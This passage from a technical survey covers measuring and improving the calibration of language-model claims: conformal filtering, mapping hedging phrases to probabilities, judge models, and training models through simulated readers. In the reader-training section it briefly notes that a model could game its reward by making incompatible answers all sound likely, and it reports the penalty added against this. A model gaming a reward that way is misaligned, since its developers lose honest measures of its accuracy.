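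Deletion can also make the text incoherent. If the sentence "The government adopted her recommendations in 1975" follows a deleted claim about Norway, a reader can't tell which government adopted them. A language model can rewrite the remaining claims as new prose, but it may fill the gaps with unscored claims, so the analyst should extract and grade the claims in the rewritten text too.

If the confidences are calibrated, the threshold can come from the cost of an error. Suppose a true claim is worth 1 point and a false one costs $L$ points. Keeping a claim with confidence $p$ is then worth $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

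$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a false claim costs 4 points, the threshold is 0.8. Many confidence scores aren't calibrated well enough for this.

### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering instead sets the threshold from graded answers, so it doesn't need calibrated confidences. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) developed the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* to control how often a filtered answer contains any false claim. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1, and grades every claim in a calibration set of $n$ answers.

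1. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, so it is 0.60 for the answer about Marsh. If the answer has no false claims, it is 0.
2. Sort these $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and take the $k$-th, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and merge them into prose.

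When $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the filter uses the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds, because $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$.

To see why this works, imagine grading a new answer and finding the threshold it needed. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among all of them. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the filter removes every false claim. In general,

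$$\Pr(\text{every claim kept in a new answer is correct}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Stricter guarantees require more graded calibration answers. For $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is larger than $n$ if there are fewer than 99 calibration answers, so there is no $k$-th threshold and the filter has to delete every claim.

The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers, and it counts an empty answer as correct. It is an average over new answers and possible calibration sets, so it doesn't apply to each answer or topic separately. If 80% of requests are about famous people and 20% about obscure ones, a filter could leave error-free text 95% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second, and still average 90%. An analyst who reuses one calibration set may also get a true rate below 90%. With 99 calibration answers, that rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points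 across calibration sets.

### Ranking matters more than calibration

Conformal filtering uses only the order of the scores. Halving every confidence score would make the scores poorly calibrated, but the thresholds would halve too, so the filter would keep the same claims. A model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.7 may be perfectly calibrated, but a filter could only keep all of its claims or none. Even random scores satisfy the conformal guarantee, but the filter then deletes far more true claims.

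*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* shows that better calibration doesn't always make confidence more useful for choosing which answers to keep. The researchers tested this on short trivia answers by Llama 3.1 8B, accepting the most confident answers first and averaging the error rate over every possible cutoff. Rescaling the model's confidences reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.046 to 0.013 but left the average error rate at 0.523. HalluMeasure, an earlier method for scoring claims, had a much higher ECE of 0.242 but a lower average error rate of 0.400.

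Confidence scores have to rank claims correctly across answers as well as within them, because the same threshold applies to every answer. If a model is generally more confident about scientists than about athletes, for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the filter will delete too many claims from athletes' biographies and too few from scientists'.

### Results on GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labeled the claims by hand, counting subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect. The best results came from consistency scores based on five more sampled answers. These are approximate results:

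| Task | Error-free answers before | Error-free answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Search questions | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

Filtering shortened most biographies without removing them entirely. It reduced a biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his occupation, his home region and the years of his birth and death. In a mathematics problem that required adding three powers of $i$, the filter removed the one GPT-4 had calculated incorrectly and left the user to finish the sum.

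Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of error-free answers closely matched the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Each split had only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, so some of that variation is sampling noise from the small test sets.

The same procedure works with any series of progressively safer versions of an answer, so it can make claims vaguer instead of deleting them. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried guaranteeing only that a chosen share of the remaining claims was correct, but the gains were small.

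### Fairer thresholds and better scores

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the filter's reliability varied by topic. When they grouped biographies by how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, a single threshold gave different error rates across groups. They therefore let the threshold depend on features of the prompt. In the simplest case, each group gets its own threshold and its own guarantee. Compared with a single threshold, this removes more claims from biographies of obscure people and fewer from those of famous people.

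They also combined four confidence scores, choosing the weights that let the filter keep the most claims. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

Even 39% is a severe cut, so their third method relaxes the guarantee when necessary. It estimates the level at which each answer would keep at least 70% of its claims, filters at that level and reports it to the user. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual share of error-free answers. They are therefore calibrated confidences for whole answers, where "correct" means that no false claim remains. Calibration doesn't show whether a 63% chance of being error-free is high enough for a patient to act on medical text.

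All these guarantees depend on the grading. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the medical answers and also judged whether reference answers supported their claims. If it tended to mark its own false claims as supported, the thresholds were too low and the real error rates were higher than reported.

### Claims that depend on each other

Filtering claims one by one works poorly for reasoning, because some steps depend on earlier ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, in which the step "$p^2$ is even" is valid only if the earlier step "$p^2 = 2q^2$" is kept. If a filter deletes the earlier step and keeps the later one, the later step is no longer justified.

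*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* has the stricter goal of making each remaining step follow from the problem, accepted knowledge and the remaining steps before it. For every possible threshold, the method deletes the low-scoring steps and then any step that relies on a deleted one. It calibrates the threshold on these pruned solutions. Pruning only after ordinary conformal filtering also removes unsupported steps, but it tends to delete more than necessary to meet the target.

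On competition mathematics problems, the method produced coherent, error-free solutions 90% of the time while keeping about 80% of the steps. Ordinary conformal filtering missed the target under this stricter definition. Only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary filtering.

The researchers gave the partial solutions back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. At a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% for the original answers to 10% after coherent filtering, but only to 26% after ordinary filtering. The method relies on a language model to identify which steps depend on which, and GPT-4o had trouble doing this for long solutions. The method also failed on biographies, where the researchers found the resulting graphs nonsensical because facts about a person have no natural order of deduction.

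### Empty answers and shifted data

A filter can meet a strict target mainly by returning nothing. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that search for documents in up to three rounds, using what they find to plan the next search. The filter scored each claim by its similarity to the retrieved documents and their similarity to the question. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. The results for GPT-4o mini on two question sets show how the filter achieved this:

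| Questions | Target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80% | 79.8% | 53.4% | 76.9% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On HotpotQA, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed every claim from most answers and barely improved the rest. The small calibration sets probably contributed. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, $k$ is 30, so the filter uses the highest of the 30 thresholds. A single calibration answer with a high-scoring false claim can then raise the threshold enough to remove every claim from most new answers.

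In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting how many answers are not empty and how many of those have no errors. They also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

They then tested the method on answers that differed from the calibration set. Thresholds learned from GPT-4's claims sometimes missed their targets on answers from smaller models, most clearly in mathematics. When the researchers replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of error-free answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target, but many more answers ended up empty.

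Cherian and colleagues' method can preserve the guarantee only under kinds of change that the analyst specifies in advance, so the analyst should grade a fresh sample whenever the model, the prompts or the claim extractor changes.

### Using confidence while writing the answer

Filtering claims out of a finished answer leaves gaps that the model could have avoided while writing. *Only Say What You Know* proposes calibration-aware generation, in which the model writes a label such as "reliable" or "unreliable" after each reasoning step, then bases its answer on the reliable steps. CURE instead has the model assign numerical confidences to its claims before a final rewrite.

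The training examples come from the model's own reasoning. VeriScore, the claim-checking system, measures the share of supported claims in each step. Each step is labeled according to whether that share meets a cutoff, so a step labeled "reliable" can still contain a false claim. GPT-5 then revises the original answer to remove or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this revision raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer in one pass.

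The researchers scored the results with a version of F1@K. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with 68.0 for reinforcement learning that used VeriScore as the reward. Both the labels and the revised answers contributed:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies | FactBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 69.0 |
| Revised answers without labels | 55.7 | 71.6 |
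| Labels with the original answers | 50.9 | 71.9 |
| Labels and revised answers | 61.1 | 77.5 |

Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the model's answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

The three Qwen3 models tested for efficiency wrote answers 56% to 63% shorter after training. Because the recall term in F1@K ignores supported claims beyond $K$, the score may miss some of the lost detail. The method also offers no guarantee like that of conformal filtering. The main evidence for its calibration is an AUC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration.

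## Turning hedging words into probabilities

Readers usually see wording such as "very likely", "I think" or a flat statement, not the numbers that a filter or a consistency score uses. To test whether that wording is calibrated, an analyst has to assign a probability to each phrase, and that choice can change the result.

### A phrase table, a judge or a range of readers

Consider an invented sentence about Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist: "It is very likely that Marsh advised the Norwegian government on dam safety."

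The simplest method is to look up the hedging phrase in a table. Psychologists, among them Wallsten and colleagues in the 1980s, asked people what probability they took such phrases to mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these surveys into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. The table gives 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.853 for "very likely", 0.655 for "likely" and 0.63 for "I think".

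A table that assigns each hedging word a fixed probability ignores the rest of the sentence. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Wallsten's experiments showed that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. "Likely" may therefore convey a higher probability in "she likely owned a car" than in "she likely won a Nobel Prize".

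A language model can instead rate the whole sentence, which also covers phrases that no table lists. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a judge model to rate each claim's decisiveness, defined as the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on the answer.

The analyst can also keep the full range of probabilities that a phrase might mean. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) represents each phrase as a distribution. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" can then both center on 0.5, with a much wider distribution for "maybe". Band and colleagues' reader-based test scores the forecasts that readers make instead of assigning numbers to phrases.

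Suppose the table value for "very likely" is 0.85 and the judge rates the Marsh sentence at 0.95. Of the people who read it, a quarter take it to mean 0.75, half 0.85 and a quarter 0.95. The claim about Norway is true, so the squared error for this sentence follows directly. Calibration needs a group of claims, so suppose the model used the same wording for 100 of them:

| Method | Reading | Squared error, this sentence | ECE if 85 of 100 are true | ECE if 95 of 100 are true |
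|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase table | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Judge model | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average over readers | 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.0275 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If 85 claims are true, the wording is perfectly calibrated under the table's probability but overconfident under the judge's. The average error over readers can't fall below 0.05, whatever share of the claims is true, because readers assign the phrase different probabilities, which can't all match that share. Replacing the distribution of readers' probabilities with its mean would hide this error and give the same result as the table.

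### How far readings differ

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured how differently people interpret hedging phrases in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The sentences covered 14 phrases, and people answered in steps of 5 from 0 to 100. Two people chose the same number for a phrase about 18% of the time. On average, a person's mean answer for a phrase differed from the group's mean by 8.9 points.

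Most of the ten language models tested gave hedging words probabilities closer to the human group's than a typical person did. GPT-4's mean probabilities were off by 4.6 points and Gemini's by 4.1, although two small models were off by more than 20. The models' probabilities also varied less than people's.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic had 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, assign probabilities to 11 phrases, and compared the results with pooled data from 20 human studies. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but tended to read them as somewhat more probable. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The average means little for this word, because some people read it as near 0% and others as near 50%.

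A more serious problem is that judge models' own knowledge affects how they read hedging phrases. When Belem and colleagues used easily checked statements, the six models closest to human readings rated the same phrases an average of 7 points lower if the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

Useless hedges can look informative if the judge that converts them into probabilities is influenced by whether the claims are true. Suppose a model writes "very likely" before every claim. The wording can't separate true claims from false ones, so its AUROC should be 0.5. If the judge detects the errors and rates "very likely" as 0.88 on true claims and 0.81 on false ones, the measured AUROC is 1. An analyst can check for this by replacing the facts in a sample of sentences with unverifiable details and seeing whether the ratings change.

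*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) avoids the problem by collecting ratings only for phrases in statements that can't be verified. It then fits a distribution to up to 180 ratings per phrase. But the ratings come from models, so the distributions may be narrower than they would be with human ratings.

Judges also need checking against human ratings. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that scores from the judge model and prompt used in the 2024 faithfulness study had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of hedges in short answers. With a different model and prompt, the correlation was 0.67 on short answers and 0.68 on 800 texts of various lengths. A newer judge in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reached 0.88 on short answers.

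A judge whose ratings are all 20 points out of 100 too high can still have a correlation of 1 with human ratings, so measuring calibration also requires measuring the size of the errors. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* With the 2024 prompt, GPT-5's ratings typically missed the average human rating by about 17 points, while those of a small model trained on human ratings missed by about 7. These figures probably understate how hard it is to match any one reader, because the researchers discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, keeping only 12,762 of 50,000.

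### Faithful wording and calibrated wording

The number for a hedge can serve two different tests. Faithfulness compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty, and calibration compares it with the facts. For an answer with $N$ claims, Yona, Aharoni and Geva define

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |d_i - c_i|,$$

where $d_i$ is the decisiveness of claim $i$ and $c_i$ is the model's confidence in it. They measure that confidence with a consistency score, the share of 20 more sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. The formula doesn't include whether the claim is true.

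Two hypothetical models show how the results can differ. Each makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. Model A states every claim plainly, which readers take as a probability of 1, and makes the same claims each time it answers. Model B writes "I think" before every claim, which readers take as a probability of about 0.6. Half of its claims have a consistency of 1, and the other half have a consistency of 0.2.

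| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 1 for every claim | 0.6 for every claim |
| Model's confidence | 1 for every claim | 1 for half, 0.2 for half |
| Share true | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0.6 |
| Calibration error | 0.4 | 0 |

Model A is faithful but badly calibrated, because it makes the same mistakes every time. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them. Model B is calibrated, but its wording doesn't show which claims it is unsure of. Hedging only the inconsistent half of its claims would help readers, provided those claims were also less accurate.

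Faithfulness is a reasonable training target because a developer can measure it without knowing the correct answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models on the models' own sampled answers with hedges added, aiming to change the wording but not the distribution of answers.

*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten datasets and found little connection between factual calibration and faithfulness for most of them. Two methods designed to improve factual calibration reduced faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

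These scores average over ten levels of model confidence, weighted equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, and without special instructions the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's hedging tracks its confidence, since a model that worded every claim as 50% likely to be true would score 0.75. An analyst should therefore also report whether decisiveness rises with confidence from claim to claim.

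A model might use hedges consistently but with meanings of its own. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They defined a hedge's meaning for a model as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge. When meanings learned from one dataset were used to predict GPT-5's confidence, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. A table of hedge probabilities fitted to a model's trivia answers may therefore be wrong for its medical answers.

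Duan and colleagues instead fitted a value to each phrase according to how often answers containing it were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in the human surveys. Software can use the fitted values to decide which answers to check. But people will still take "very likely" to mean about 0.85, so the low calibration error of the fitted values doesn't mean the wording is calibrated for them.

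### Which claims a hedge covers

In long text, the analyst also has to match each hedge to the claims it covers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva give the example of an answer that plainly calls Barack Obama a politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Both hedges concern the birth year, so a single rating for the whole answer would wrongly treat his profession as uncertain too.

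The grammar doesn't always show which claims a hedge covers. "I think Marsh was born in Dundee, studied at Edinburgh and wrote *Rivers Under Ice*" could express doubt about all three claims or only the birthplace. If "I think" means 0.63 and a plain claim means 0.95, the average confidence is 0.63 if the hedge covers all three claims and 0.84 if it covers only the first. If 80% of the claims in such sentences are true, the model is underconfident by 0.17 on the first reading or overconfident by 0.04 on the second. The analyst should choose a reading before grading, then rescore the ambiguous sentences with the other one to see how much the result changes.

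One claim can also carry several hedges. Duan and colleagues average the hedges' probabilities, citing evidence that people do the same, so "I think it is very likely" becomes about 0.74. This works for hedges on a single claim, but averaging all the hedges in a paragraph would mix up doubts about different facts.

Blanket disclaimers, such as "I am not a doctor", apply to the whole answer, so they don't help a reader find the doubtful claim. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that, of 35,055 answers to mental-health questions, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Qwen 3.5 Plus included the disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 other models did so in fewer than 2%. The advice to see a professional appeared in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians about the same cases.

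Lowering the confidence of every claim in an answer because of a disclaimer would change the model's calibration error but not how the claims rank by confidence within that answer. Scoring the text with and without the disclaimer shows how much the result depends on it.

Plain statements matter even more, because they are so common. The judge in *MetaFaith* rated unhedged answers close to 1 even when the model was very unsure. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows how far that can be from actual accuracy. It had two models separate what they knew themselves from what their sources stated, and grouped the claims from the models' own knowledge by wording:

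| Wording | Qwen: share of answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: share of answers | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 79.9% | 42% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 41.7% | 20% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28.3% | 10% | 30.0% |
| No hedge | 67% | 58.7% | 29% | 61.1% |

The hedges were in a sensible order, but plain statements were much less accurate than openly confident ones. Qwen's unhedged answers alone add 0.24 to its ECE if readers take a plain statement to mean a probability of 0.95, and 0.11 if they take it to mean 0.75. For a model that seldom hedges, the probability assigned to plain statements can therefore matter more than the rest of the phrase table.

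### How often models hedge, and on which claims

In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted hedges in long answers. They asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to write about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each prompt listed the facts to include and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. A fact counted as unknown to a model if the model failed all five attempts at a direct question about that fact.

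The models rarely hedged on facts they didn't know. GPT-4 hedged most often, on 6% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged on only 1%. The published rates imply that the models hedged on about 0.5% to 7% of all the requested facts.

Many of these hedges were also on the wrong claims. For nine of the ten models, fewer than half of the hedges were on facts the model didn't know, and for GPT-4 only 14% were. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a fact that a model got right once in five attempts counted as known, and hedging such a fact is reasonable.

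Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on long answers with hedges. The model then hedged 41% of unknown facts, up from 1%, and 60% of its hedges were on unknown facts, up from 41%. But it correctly stated only 58% of the facts it knew, down from 82%. *LoGU* (2024) similarly found that training a model to imitate hedged examples produced more hedges without making them accurate. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers helped the model place hedges more accurately.

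More recent evidence on short answers also shows that hedges are only loosely related to errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, without asking them to hedge. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.56. Half of the prompts left out a detail needed to answer, such as which chief a question was about. The models hedged 27% of their wrong guesses on these prompts and 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

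Asking a model to hedge helps somewhat. Tao, Yeh and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to hedge when uncertain, then converted its wording into probabilities using a model they had trained. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5 mini's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.34. On the easier NQ-Open questions, it fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.60.

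## Judging hedged text by its readers' forecasts

An analyst can ask readers to use a hedged text to forecast the answer to a question, then check whether their forecasts are calibrated. This leaves the interpretation of each hedge to the readers, so the analyst doesn't have to assign it a number. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition, a test and a training method on this idea.

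### Calibration for a particular reader

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist, and later needs to know which university she attended. From the biography $z$ and the question $x$, the user forms a forecast $f(x,z)$, which gives each possible answer a probability. It might be 0.6 for Glasgow, 0.3 for Edinburgh and 0.1 for St Andrews. Let $c$ be the highest of these probabilities, here 0.6. The model's text is calibrated for this reader if, over many texts and questions,

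$$\Pr(\text{the reader's top answer is correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Reader ECE measures departures from this condition. It is ordinary ECE with $c$ in place of the model's confidence.

A stricter version of the definition applies to the whole forecast. Among all questions where the reader assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers, the first answer should be right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%.

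The reader works out which claims a hedge covers and what the tone implies, so the analyst needs no rules for either. But calibration then depends on the reader as well as the text, because readers interpret the same hedge differently.

### What calibrated forecasts are worth

Suppose a reader gains 1 point by acting on a true claim, loses 4 by acting on a false one and gets 0 by not acting. These are the same stakes as in the earlier rule for keeping a claim, so the reader should act only on claims with a probability above 0.8. Here are three ways to write about a set of claims of which 60% are true:

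| Wording | What the reader does | Result the reader expects | Actual result per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds certain every time | Always acts | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| States 60% every time | Never acts | 0 | 0 |
| States 90% for half the claims and 30% for the rest, both accurately | Acts on the first half | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The certain wording costs the reader $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1.0$ per decision, while the honest 60% costs nothing.

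Band and colleagues prove that readers with calibrated forecasts can correctly predict the average result of their decisions, and that taking the forecasts at face value works at least as well as the alternative decision rules the theorem covers. With the simpler definition of calibration, these guarantees apply only to a choice between acting on the most likely answer and not acting, as in the example. A doctor who wants a treatment that also covers the second most likely diagnosis needs forecasts that meet the stricter definition.

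The guarantees don't make forecasts informative. The second and third wordings are both calibrated, but only the third earns the reader anything.

Readers also differ in what they stand to lose. Let $t$ be the probability above which a reader acts, and scale the stakes so that acting on a true claim gains $1-t$ and acting on a false one loses $t$. If readers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average payoff from a forecast $c$ with outcome $y$ is

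$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,y - (c-y)^2\,\bigr].$$

For a given accuracy, then, the average payoff depends only on the Brier score of the readers' forecasts. The three wordings in the table would give average payoffs of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.225. Wu and colleagues derived a reward of the same form for training a model to state its own confidence. An analyst who doesn't know the readers' stakes should therefore report the Brier score of the readers' forecasts as well as reader ECE.

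### Training a model through a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write paragraphs that lead readers to calibrated forecasts. The training questions came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

1. **Write prompts.** A language model turns each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject.
2. **Sample paragraphs.** Llama writes eight paragraphs for each prompt.
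3. **Summarize them.** Claude 2 merges the eight into one paragraph and states a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. If six of eight paragraphs said that Marsh studied in Glasgow, the summary might give that a 75% chance.
4. **Fine-tune.** Llama learns from 10,000 prompts and summaries to write such a paragraph in one attempt.
5. **Build a surrogate reader.** Claude forecasts answers from the fine-tuned model's paragraphs, and two smaller models learn to imitate it. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph and the other gives each a probability. They are much cheaper to run than Claude or human readers.
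6. **Reinforce.** The model writes paragraphs for questions from a further set of 40,000. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate reader gives to the correct answer.

One test question was about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (the correct answer is a silencer). The trained model's paragraph gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. If a reader took those numbers literally, the training reward would be $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$. If the paragraph named only the Maxim gun, the reader would give the silencer no probability and the reward would be −9.21, the lowest value the method allows. Because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest average reward if its text leads the reader to the true probabilities.

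The surrogate reader rates each answer separately, so its probabilities can add up to more than 1. A model could exploit this by making several incompatible answers all sound likely. The full reward therefore includes a penalty:

$$r = \ln f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|1 - \sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|,$$

where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability of the correct answer and the sum covers all answers. Band and colleagues prove that the reward remains proper if $\lambda$ is above 1, and they use 5. A further term keeps the model's writing close to that of the fine-tuned version.

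### Results for questions and biographies

The main comparison was with a factuality baseline, a version of Llama 2 7B rewarded for paragraphs containing the right answer, which wrote without hedges. Claude 2 simulated the reader, and human readers judged paragraphs for 1,008 of the TriviaQA questions. Jeopardy is another trivia set, SciQ has science exam questions, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts.

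| Questions and reader | Factuality baseline: accuracy | ECE | Fine-tuning only: accuracy | ECE | Full training: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, human | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA, simulated | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy, simulated | 64.1% | 0.359 | 62.5% | 0.162 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ, simulated | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
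| BioASQ, simulated | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |

Full training gave the lowest error on every set, and reinforcement learning improved both accuracy and ECE over fine-tuning alone. On TriviaQA, the trained model also matched a procedure that requires much more computation, in which Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each test question and Claude summarized them (ECE 0.112). GPT-4 reached 0.119 without training when its prompt included eight such summaries as examples. Simply telling GPT-4 to state its uncertainty gave an ECE of 0.212, barely better than the 0.220 for its ordinary paragraphs.

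The gap between the trained model and the factuality baseline depends heavily on how readers interpret unhedged statements. For the simulated tests, Band and colleagues set the confidence of unhedged text to 1, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. The human readers were told to take the text literally, and they produced the same result. If readers instead took an unhedged statement to mean 0.8, the baseline's ECE on TriviaQA would be about 0.17, the same as for fine-tuning alone. Readers who had learned that the baseline is right 63% of the time could reach an ECE of 0, although they couldn't tell its good paragraphs from its bad ones. The reliability diagrams are better evidence for the method, because forecasts from the trained model's text covered a wide range and stayed close to the diagonal. The results tables don't include AUROC or the Brier score, which would have measured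 this directly.

Calibration was also worse on questions less like trivia. On BioASQ, accuracy was 38.9% and ECE was 0.342, so the average forecast could have been as high as 0.73.

A separate test used biographies of 500 people, without reader questions. Claude 2 split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. It also assigned each claim a confidence, based on the stated percentage or, for verbal hedges, on a short table of phrases. The score is therefore a claim-level ECE.

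| Model | Accuracy of claims | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, factuality baseline | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning only | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Llama 2 7B, full training | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, told to state its uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.210 |

Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from vaguer claims. Band and colleagues suggest this explanation for the fine-tuned model, whose claims tended to be less precise. In their example about the car designer Rory Byrne, the baseline's biography gives five specific years. The fully trained model's biography gives none, but it expresses certainty that Byrne had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. Full training raised accuracy over the baseline by 6.9 percentage points in the biographies, where each model chose its own claims, but by only 0.5 to 1.7 points when both models had to answer the same question.

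### Which readers and which questions

The human readers in this study were carefully selected. Band and colleagues gave 117 crowdworkers a sample task with an unambiguous answer, and 32 passed. They kept the best 15 after an hour-long test, then dropped five whose judgments had begun to disagree with Claude's. The remaining readers also saw the correct answer, which could have influenced their forecasts, because they had to mark whether the top answer in the text matched it. The results show that careful people can extract calibrated probabilities from the text, but they are weaker evidence about casual readers.

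Many of the confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation, but the correlation between the human readers' confidence and Claude's was still only 0.63 for the fully trained model. Band and colleagues leave open how closely people and models agree on vaguer wording, and suggest tailoring hedges to particular groups of readers.

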